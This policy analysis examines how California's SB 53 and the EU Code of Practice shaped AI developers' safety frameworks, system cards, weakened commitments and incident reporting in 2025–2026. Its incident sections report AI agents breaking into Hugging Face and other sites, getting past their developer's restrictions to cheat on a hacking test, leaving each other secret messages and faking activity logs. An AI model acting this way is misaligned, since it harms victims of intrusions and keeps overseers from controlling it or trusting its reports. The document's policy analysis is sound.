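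Mistral still had no public framework in late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and it was not among the twelve developers in Zhu's collection in September 2026. Mistral signed the Code, so it should have given the AI Office a framework if it has a model with systemic risk. But the Code does not always require signatories to publish a summary, so the public record does not show whether Mistral complied fully in private or wrote nothing.

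Zhu's collection also allows a rough comparison with companies that SB 53 probably doesn't cover. Of its twelve companies, the seven most likely to be covered are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All of them except Amazon published a new or revised document between the signing of SB 53 and September 2026. Of the other five (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA), only Naver did. Some of this gap existed before the law, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had issued new versions earlier in 2025. Meta and Microsoft had not, but both revised their frameworks within about three months of the law taking effect.

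The laws probably raised the minimum that a covered company writes down, mainly at Meta, but there is little public evidence that they changed the minimum it does in practice. They also did much less to create frameworks than a before-and-after comparison might suggest, because all the large American developers had published one by February 2025.

### Late and missing system cards

System cards may provide the strongest case for a legal duty to publish, because companies kept releasing models without them. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model and published its model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card and published one in August. All three companies had made voluntary promises about safety reporting.

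SB 53 requires a developer to post its report before making a new frontier model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If Grok 4 took more than 10^26 operations to train, as outsiders generally assume, a similar release in 2026 would violate the law from the first day. A delay like Google's could also be a violation, although a company might dispute that for a model it labels experimental. SB 53 exempts releases to third parties that are primarily for developing or evaluating the model. That exemption seems unlikely to cover a preview open to the general public, but no court has considered the question.

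When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025, it could decide for itself whether the model counted as a frontier model. SB 53 removes that discretion by basing the definition on training compute. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the law would have required a report.

It is harder to say whether cards were more punctual after 1 January 2026, because there doesn't seem to be a public count that compares the two periods. A good count would list every release by the covered companies in 2025 and 2026, with the date of each card, and separate the models that probably passed 10^26 operations from those that probably didn't. The law would be a good explanation if cards became more punctual only for the larger models, but a change in industry norms would fit better if they became more punctual for all models.

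The Grok 4 case suggests some caution about crediting the law. xAI published the missing card before the California Legislature had passed SB 53. The EU's duties had begun a few weeks earlier, but developers had until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Public criticism is probably a better explanation for the card's publication.

### Why relabelling was easy

A company that already published thorough system cards had little to change, since a system card can serve as SB 53's transparency report. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), existing cards may need updating to be specific enough for the law. Most of the likely gaps, such as missing contact information for the company, take only a few lines to fill.

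OpenAI records its risk assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report, the EU's term, and says this is what California calls a transparency report. But the EU document is confidential and the Californian one must be public, so the two can't be identical. OpenAI also publishes system cards when it launches models, and these presumably meet California's requirement. The same tests can be used for a system card, a transparency report and a Model Report.

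Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and wrote that its requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. Companies usually find it easier to support a law that requires what they already do, so the endorsement is good evidence that Anthropic expected to change little. Anthropic did want the state to require more detail about tests and mitigations, which would have been less of a burden for Anthropic than for its competitors.

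California has not yet decided how detailed the frameworks should be. In November 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect, Singer and colleagues listed this among the choices the state faces in implementing it. Until the state decides, a company can meet most of the ten headings with fairly general prose.

### Is a form, a deadline and a penalty a change in itself?

Supporters of the laws could argue that they did more than relabel existing documents. A fixed format makes omissions easier to see and gives a company like Meta a reason to address a subject it had skipped. A deadline makes a late card a violation, and liability gives readers a reason to believe what the company wrote.

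The deadline is the most convincing of the three, because the lapses in 2025 were mostly about timing and a regulator can easily check a date. The form is useful but limited, because no standard sets how much detail is required.

As ZwillGen notes, SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, and prohibits large developers from making such statements about compliance with their own frameworks. Consumer-protection law already banned deceptive business claims, including lies in a system card, but SB 53 makes it far clearer that the ban applies to safety claims. SB 53 probably also covers false claims about a voluntary policy such as the Preparedness Framework, because these are statements about managing catastrophic risk.

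But liability affects what companies write as well as whether it is true. ZwillGen advises legal teams to decide which parts of their protocols and results they can safely withhold, but warns that too many redactions would defeat the purpose. OpenAI's legal department decides which updates to the Frontier Governance Framework are necessary and oversees them. Documents controlled by lawyers may be more accurate than the old voluntary ones but less informative.

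The best argument for formalisation is that it stops companies from backing out. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 ensures that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows. This is persuasive for whatever a company puts in its compliance document, but much less so for the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic kept outside the law's reach and rewrote two months later. Having two documents lets a company put its most ambitious promises in the one it can change without a penalty, so the law mainly protects the less ambitious text. That may still be better than not making the ambitious promises at all, which a cautious lawyer might otherwise recommend.

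### What outsiders cannot see

The public does not see the risk summaries and incident reports that developers send to Cal OES. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly report, but it will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. It probably won't show which companies sent risk summaries or how thorough those summaries were.

Even more of the EU material is confidential. Signatories send the AI Office their Model Reports and full frameworks, and must send each framework update within five business days. The AI Office should so have the complete framework that OpenAI has published only in summary. It may also have the versions of Anthropic's compliance framework that are no longer on the portal, if Anthropic submitted the same text.

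This means the grades could be too low or too high. A company may have barely changed its public framework but run new tests and described them in a long Model Report, while another may have published a much longer framework but reported only existing practices to the AI Office. The first possibility matters most for Mistral, and for manipulation testing at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The grades in the table are based on each document's public text. "New" means the company probably would not have written the material without a legal duty. This is a lower standard than showing that the company runs a new test.

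| Document | Relation to earlier documents | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025 to July 2026) | Sits beside the Responsible Scaling Policy | Mostly formalised; manipulation tiers new | Research-automation threshold follows the voluntary policy; security audits moved over with less detail |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Sits beside the Preparedness Framework | Mostly relabelled; some loss-of-control tiers and EU procedures new | CBRN and cyber thresholds carry over almost unchanged |
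| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Revision | Formalised | Moderate changes, now with an itemised changelog in the document |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2026) | Revision | Formalised, with a looser review schedule | Cut its reviews to the legal minimum |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) | Replaced the Frontier AI Framework | Much new text; mix of new and formalised practice unknown | 57 additions to a framework that had 49 commitments |
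| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (December 2025) | Renamed the Risk Management Framework | Relabelled | 39 of 43 commitments kept without material change |
| xAI, same framework (June 2026) | Revision | Formalised in the Code's terms, but less specific | Replaced a numerical limit with general criteria |
| Mistral AI | No public framework | Cannot be graded | Any framework is confidential |
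| System cards used as transparency reports | Continue earlier cards | Formalised | Same documents, now with a deadline and a penalty |
| Model Reports and summaries for Cal OES | No earlier equivalent with these recipients | New as filings; contents cannot be graded | Confidential |

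## Once promises became enforceable, did developers keep them or weaken them?

In the first half of 2026, just after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each revised a safety framework and loosened some of its commitments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had also loosened commitments in earlier revisions, when no law penalised a company for breaking its framework. So the 2026 revisions alone don't show that SB 53 caused the loosening, but the law does give companies a reason to promise less.

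### Why a penalty can work in both directions

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer that finds a promise inconvenient can keep it, break it and risk a penalty, or rewrite it. The law allows developers to rewrite a promise without anyone's approval, as long as they publish a justification.

Supporters of the law expected the penalty to make companies keep their promises. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, the requirements it welcomed included being "publicly accountable" for framework commitments or facing fines.

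Enforcement can also create the opposite incentive, to make promises vaguer. In a hypothetical case, one company promises to test every new model for 20 days before release, and its competitor promises to test "for an appropriate period". If both test for five days, only the first company has broken its framework. Its lawyers would probably advise it to adopt the competitor's wording.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article for the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that companies that write their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. Gallagher agrees with the AI policy writer Dean Ball that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but wants an independent body to write them, as in financial accounting.

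The maximum fine is small enough to weaken both predictions. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty, in less than a day. If a fine that small can't make a company keep an expensive promise, it can't make the company delete one either. Companies would probably worry more about a public finding that they had broken a safety law.

Companies can also leave the promise in place and decide that it doesn't apply yet, because they judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

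### How often companies weakened their commitments

Zhu is the first to systematically measure how frameworks change and how much of the change companies disclose. Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve developers, along with whatever each company published to explain its revisions. Seven companies had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions: four from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI.

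The comparison produced 710 rows, each one a commitment in the earlier version or a new one in the later version. An Anthropic Claude model coded every row first. Zhu then checked 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. Later, the model repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any repeat disagreed with the existing codes.

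**What companies disclosed.** For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Some changes easily pass this test, such as Meta's looser rule for releasing "high" risk models, which Meta stated in its changelog. Others fail completely. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions this change.

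Many changes fall in between. Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from its threshold for models that speed up AI research, leaving only "substantially accelerating", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Someone reading the announcement would know that the definitions had changed but not that this one no longer included a number.

The eight revisions that came with an explanation contained 392 material changes. Zhu's strict measure counts a change as undisclosed if it couldn't be identified from the company's account, which was true of 252 changes (64%). The lenient measure counts only the 118 changes (30%) that the account didn't mention even in general terms. These figures exclude the four xAI revisions, which had no explanation.

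Across all twelve revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and 230 of these changes (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That percentage excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, slightly under half of all material changes were weakenings, removals or moves. A new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one, but a revision that adds many more commitments than it drops is not simply a retreat.

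Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, they failed to make the change clear for 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, they failed to mention the subject of the change at nearly equal rates, 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings.

The 64% figure is fairly stable, but the 30% figure is not. The latter was 53% until Zhu re-examined the disputed rows and moved many from "silent" to "partially announced". Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and whether they weakened a commitment, but agreement on whether the company had announced the change was only about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A model made by one of the companies under study also did much of the work, which is another reason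 for caution. The finding that most changes to existing commitments were weakenings held in every check, including leaving out each company in turn.

### Did anything change on 1 January 2026?

Zhu split the revisions by whether the later version came out before or after SB 53 took effect. The table shows the results. Its last row is calculated from Zhu's counts for each revision.

| Measure | Before 1 January 2026 | After |
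|---|---|---|
| Changes not identifiable in the company's account (strict) | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |
| Changes not mentioned even in general terms (lenient) | 35 of 153 (23%) | 83 of 239 (35%) |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 113 of 144 (78%) | 117 of 162 (72%) |
| The same, as a share of all changes including additions | 113 of 197 (57%) | 117 of 283 (41%) |

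The figures in the first two rows rose, but they should have fallen if SB 53's duty to justify revisions had made companies more open. The third row fell slightly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the penalty had led to widespread weakening of promises. The comparison therefore gives little support to either prediction, though it is too weak to rule out either one.

The first two rows are based on three revisions before the date (by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and five after it (by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Naver). Chance could easily produce the seven-point gap in the first row even if all 392 changes were independent, and they are not, because one team at one company usually writes a whole revision and its changelog. Anthropic and Meta account for 112 of the 160 unidentified changes after the date.

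The two groups also contain different companies and different kinds of document. SB 53 probably doesn't cover Naver, and the Anthropic document in the later group is its voluntary policy. Without those two, 85 of 129 changes (66%) were unidentifiable, almost the same result. The "before" group isn't free of regulation either, because Google DeepMind published its September 2025 revision after the EU's duties had begun. Companies' models were also much more capable by 2026, and nobody knows how the companies would have revised their frameworks that year without SB 53.

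Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a revision in both groups. The share of unidentifiable changes fell from 75% to 48% at Google DeepMind and rose from 56% to 67% at Anthropic. California can enforce Google DeepMind's only framework, but the law does not cover the policy Anthropic revised. We would expect this pattern if the law improved disclosure where it applied, but two companies are far too few to establish that it did.

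Another small sign in the law's favour is that Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without a new version number, and all nine replacements came before SB 53 took effect. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework this way, so that it no longer covered models that merely matched the frontier. A covered company that did this in 2026 without publishing a justification would probably break the law.

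### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The most prominent weakening of 2026 was version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February. Anthropic had described earlier versions as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 promises a delay only if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead.

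Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily argue that the risk was low. Slower evidence, including a large laboratory trial, didn't show clearly that the risk was high either.
- **Politics.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal safety legislation had made little progress.
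- **Safeguards that no company could build alone.** Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a further reason. He wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting otherwise could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but his account shows that a strict promise can distort a company's judgement of whether the promise applies.

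Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Gallagher objects mainly to Anthropic's use of a separate, thinner document to comply with the law, and argues that if the most safety-conscious company treats legislation as an exercise in minimising its commitments, the rest of the industry will follow.

Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively but reached a more favourable view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the research blog of the AI governance institute GovAI. They point out that the pledge was never unconditional. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version widened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 kept the safeguards already in place and added regular Risk Reports,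 which assess overall risk and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. Williams and Freund think it better for Anthropic to drop a promise openly than to keep one it wouldn't follow.

Their argument is more persuasive about honesty than about safety. They acknowledge that a published report calling the risk unacceptable will not cause the reaction that a pause would. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency. Anthropic's openness was also limited. It explained the revision in over 14,000 words, by Zhu's count, but a reader could identify only 28 of the 86 material changes from that explanation.

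SB 53 almost certainly didn't limit the change, because Anthropic had kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document outside the law. But this separation mattered less here than critics suggest. If the policy had been Anthropic's SB 53 framework, the company could still have dropped the pledge by publishing the new version with a justification, which it did on the same day. Keeping the policy voluntary protects Anthropic from a penalty for breaking a promise that is still in place, but the company didn't need that protection to withdraw the pledge.

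The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to the old pledge because it restricts releases, but each company sets its own criteria. It doesn't stop a company from training a model, and in February the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

The law also probably didn't cause the change. According to Zhu, Anthropic had already weakened the pledge in October 2024, almost a year before Newsom signed SB 53. In 2023, Anthropic had committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't comply with its own safety procedures. The 2024 version replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if the required safeguards weren't ready, and the changelog didn't list the difference. Competition is a better explanation for both revisions, since the law applied to neither.

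### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation that a company had broken its framework under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model rated High without safeguards.

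A High rating in cybersecurity is supposed to trigger four kinds of protection: tighter security, safeguards against misuse by customers, help for cyber defenders, and safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally at large scale. Misalignment here means that a model deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against their intentions.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place. The Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's only published framework in February, so the charge was that OpenAI had violated SB 53.

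OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) already contained the company's defence. In a note there, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High cyber rating required the safeguards. It had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model hadn't shown such autonomy and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

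The parties dispute whether the framework's safeguards requirement applied, but they seem to agree on most of the facts. OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal models reviewed their activity only afterwards, so it couldn't prevent harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that this fell short of what a formal report on internal safeguards would need. If the requirement applied, OpenAI had probably broken the framework.

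OpenAI had little evidence on that point. It admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes and the judgement of its internal safety advisers. The same system card reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". This doesn't prove long-range autonomy, but it makes a confident denial harder to accept. OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution because it couldn't rule the capability out, but it treated the lack of good evidence on autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

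Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that two other critics, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed. Their reading may well be the most natural one, since OpenAI conceded that its text could give that impression. It is harder to say whether OpenAI violated SB 53, because it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note.

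The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before releasing the model. OpenAI could easily have done this under SB 53 by publishing an amended framework and a justification. Instead, it put its interpretation in a system card and promised to clarify the framework in future versions. Zhu's collection, which runs to September 2026, contains no later version.

Later events didn't settle the matter. California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation. In May, OpenAI named a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its SB 53 framework. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face after reportedly working independently for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly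 had long-range autonomy.

Several experts told Nolan that these models might even have reached "Critical", the level at which the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about this. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for dispute, because the threshold requires a model to find exploits "of all severity levels". By then the pledge to halt was in a document that OpenAI no longer presented as its legal framework, and Nolan described it as voluntary.

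According to Gallagher, Google avoided a similar commitment in February. Its framework promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". An update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, then said that it had run additional ones. It may have kept the promise, but it published nothing at the time that would let outsiders check.

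### Which incentive was stronger?

The evidence fits better with companies promising less once promises became enforceable than with the law making them keep their promises. But the law seems to have had more effect on how companies word their promises, and which documents they put them in, than on how often they weaken them. Companies weakened commitments at about the same rate before the law, so competition and more capable models are probably the main causes of the weakening.

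Where the law's influence is visible, it often pushed developers toward more flexible commitments. The clearest admission came from Microsoft, which cut its framework reviews to the legal minimum and cited regulation as the reason. The next best case is xAI, which dropped its 50% limit on lying in the MASK benchmark six months after SB 53 made the limit enforceable. The limit had been inconvenient from the start. A week after setting it in August 2025, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit. xAI may have dropped the limit because it feared penalties, or because it wanted to match the language of the EU's Code.

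Meta's 57 new commitments are the main evidence against the view that enforceability leads developers to promise less, because a company that mostly feared being held to its own text would not have added them. SB 53 requires companies to address a list of subjects, so they can't respond to the penalty by saying nothing, but the law seems to have produced more commitments without making them more precise.

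There is no public case of a developer that delayed a release or ran a test because SB 53 made a promise binding. Such a case would normally stay inside the company, so the lack of public examples is limited evidence that the law had no effect. If a lawyer insisted on another week of testing, for example, that would not appear in a framework or a system card.

The Codex dispute suggests that the larger weakness is that developers decide for themselves whether a promise applies. OpenAI didn't need to delete its commitment or admit to breaking it, because it could judge that the condition hadn't been met. Illinois's yearly audit, which begins in 2028, could help, since an auditor with access to internal documents could ask what evidence supported that judgement.

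## When AI agents caused real incidents in 2026, did the reporting duties work?

Developers also decide, at least at first, whether an event is serious enough to report. That judgement mattered in the summer of 2026, when the public learned that AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems. None of the known incidents clearly met California's definition of a reportable incident. The EU's rules worked better, because the Commission heard about the two best-known cases before the companies announced them. But the public learned about the incidents from a victim, from outside researchers and from announcements that no law required.

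### What developers must report, and when

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, and the fourth covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports through a Cal OES portal. Cal OES must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's.

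Late amendments to SB 53 added the condition that stolen weights or a loss of control must lead to death or bodily injury, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary posted online after Newsom signed the bill.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline in days for reporting a serious incident, but the Code of Practice does for its signatories. The limit is two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025) and five days for cybersecurity breaches (BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

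| Rules | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Code of Practice | Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or property | Up to 15 days |
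| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours |

The Code's reporting period starts when a signatory becomes aware of the event, even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. The Code also calls for much more information than California does. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists a timeline, the harm caused, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

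Because companies may fear that a report will be used against them, the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to EU privacy law, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to a sanction, but suggests it is too early to tell how well the principle will hold up.

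### What developers did before these rules

Developers had security teams before 2025, and several had promised in the White House commitments to reward outsiders who reported flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic published occasional reports on customers who misused their models. But the companies chose which events to describe and when, and no law gave them a deadline for telling a government that their own models had caused harm.

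The closest existing duty was California's requirement that hacked companies disclose data breaches. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that no comparable public disclosure rule applies to the developer of a model that does the hacking.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. This formalised existing practice at companies that already had a response process. The Code goes further by asking signatories to track relevant information before an incident, because records are often scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices a problem.

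### Did the Hugging Face breach count in California?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and announced this the next day.

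Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the breach with each of SB 53's four kinds of incident. They ruled out three because the breach caused no death, injury or mass damage:

- **Weights.** There is no sign that anyone stole or altered model weights, and nobody was hurt.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The damage was far below the law's threshold.
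- **Loss of control.** OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. Without the late amendment, this would probably have been the easiest ground for requiring a report.

That leaves deception, which has three conditions, the first being that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that this condition was met. The agents had got past OpenAI's restrictions to cheat on a test, but nothing public in July showed whether they had tried to hide it. METR published its investigation on 26 August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make it much easier to argue that the first condition was met.

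The second condition is that the deception happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This condition was probably met, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether its agents would deceive the company. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception.

The third condition, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena doubted that a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries showed this. One could reply that a model can show that a catastrophe has become more likely without causing one. About 700 agents had joined a cyberattack that nobody ordered, and SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the routes to catastrophe. Still, the statute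 also requires a link to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which would be difficult to prove.

The state took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR published the evidence of faked logs 16 days later. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow's conclusion may still be right, because it remains doubtful that the third condition was met, but a developer with the same facts could reasonably have filed a report to be safe.

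### When was a report due, and who was told?

If the breach had qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report to Cal OES would have been due by 4 August. The Code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach would have ended on 25 July, and the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois will apply from 2027 would have ended on 23 July. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, so a stricter deadline alone would not have made the news public sooner.

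An earlier discovery date would change this. OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May, two months before the breach. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI over the breach. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the breach, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were misusing other people's systems. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

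METR and Redwood Research could not settle the question because OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and responded. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery gives a developer little reason to look harder for incidents, because a company that monitors its agents badly discovers incidents later and its reports are due later.

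**The AI Office.** On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This means the Commission knew about OpenAI's incident by 21 July, within about a day of the company's own finding. The officials described a bilateral briefing, expected more information and had not decided whether to follow up "more formally", so the briefing may not have been a formal incident report.

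There is no public sign that OpenAI reported the breach to Cal OES. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, without naming them. OpenAI may have filed a voluntary report without the public knowing, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

The difference in what OpenAI is known to have told the two regulators is some of the better evidence that a reporting duty affected behaviour, because the company, the event and the week were the same. The EU's rules plausibly covered the breach, and OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public. California's rules probably did not cover it, and OpenAI isn't known to have told the state. The duty isn't the only explanation, because the Commission would gain the power to fine OpenAI on 2 August, under the same law that created the duty,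 and the company had good reason to seem cooperative.

### Does the EU's duty cover models under test?

The EU's advantage depends on whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing, which is disputed. The Act exempts some research and testing before a product reaches the market, and Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers think this exemption excludes such incidents.

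Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model, and described only the second as pre-release. This suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, which makes it easier to argue that the Act applied. That argument would be harder to make for a breach caused only by an unreleased model, and unreleased models are usually a company's most capable.

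SB 53 covers frontier models whether or not the developer has released them, so it applies to the models that matter most. The EU's rules may miss models still being tested, but they cover more kinds of event than California's, which cover too few.

### Other incidents in 2026

The table lists the Hugging Face breach with three other cases.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who found out, and how |
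|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic told the Commission, then the public on 30 July |
| OpenAI agents, DseWiki in Germany | 11 May to 2 July | Unclear | Outside researchers and Reuters exposed it in early September; OpenAI also reported it to the Commission |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI told the Commission, then the public on 21 July |
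| OpenAI agents, Australian Medicare portal | August or earlier | August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September |

Anthropic's breaches happened during cybersecurity tests that the company believed were isolated from the internet. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left them connected. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so more than three months may have passed between the first breach and the announcement. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, and Meta disclosed a similar case around the same time. The timing suggests that the publicity led other companies to check their records or to publish what they already knew.

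DseWiki is a collaborative website for developers. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to store results and leave hints for later agents, and some tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). On 7 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but he declined to give its date. If OpenAI filed it in July, the EU's duty had produced a report before the public knew about the incident. If OpenAI filed it in September, the researchers and Reuters probably prompted it.

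The Medicare portal belongs to Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. If the event was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, and if the Code applies to harm outside the EU, OpenAI should have sent the AI Office a first report by 5 September at the latest. It is not public whether OpenAI did so.

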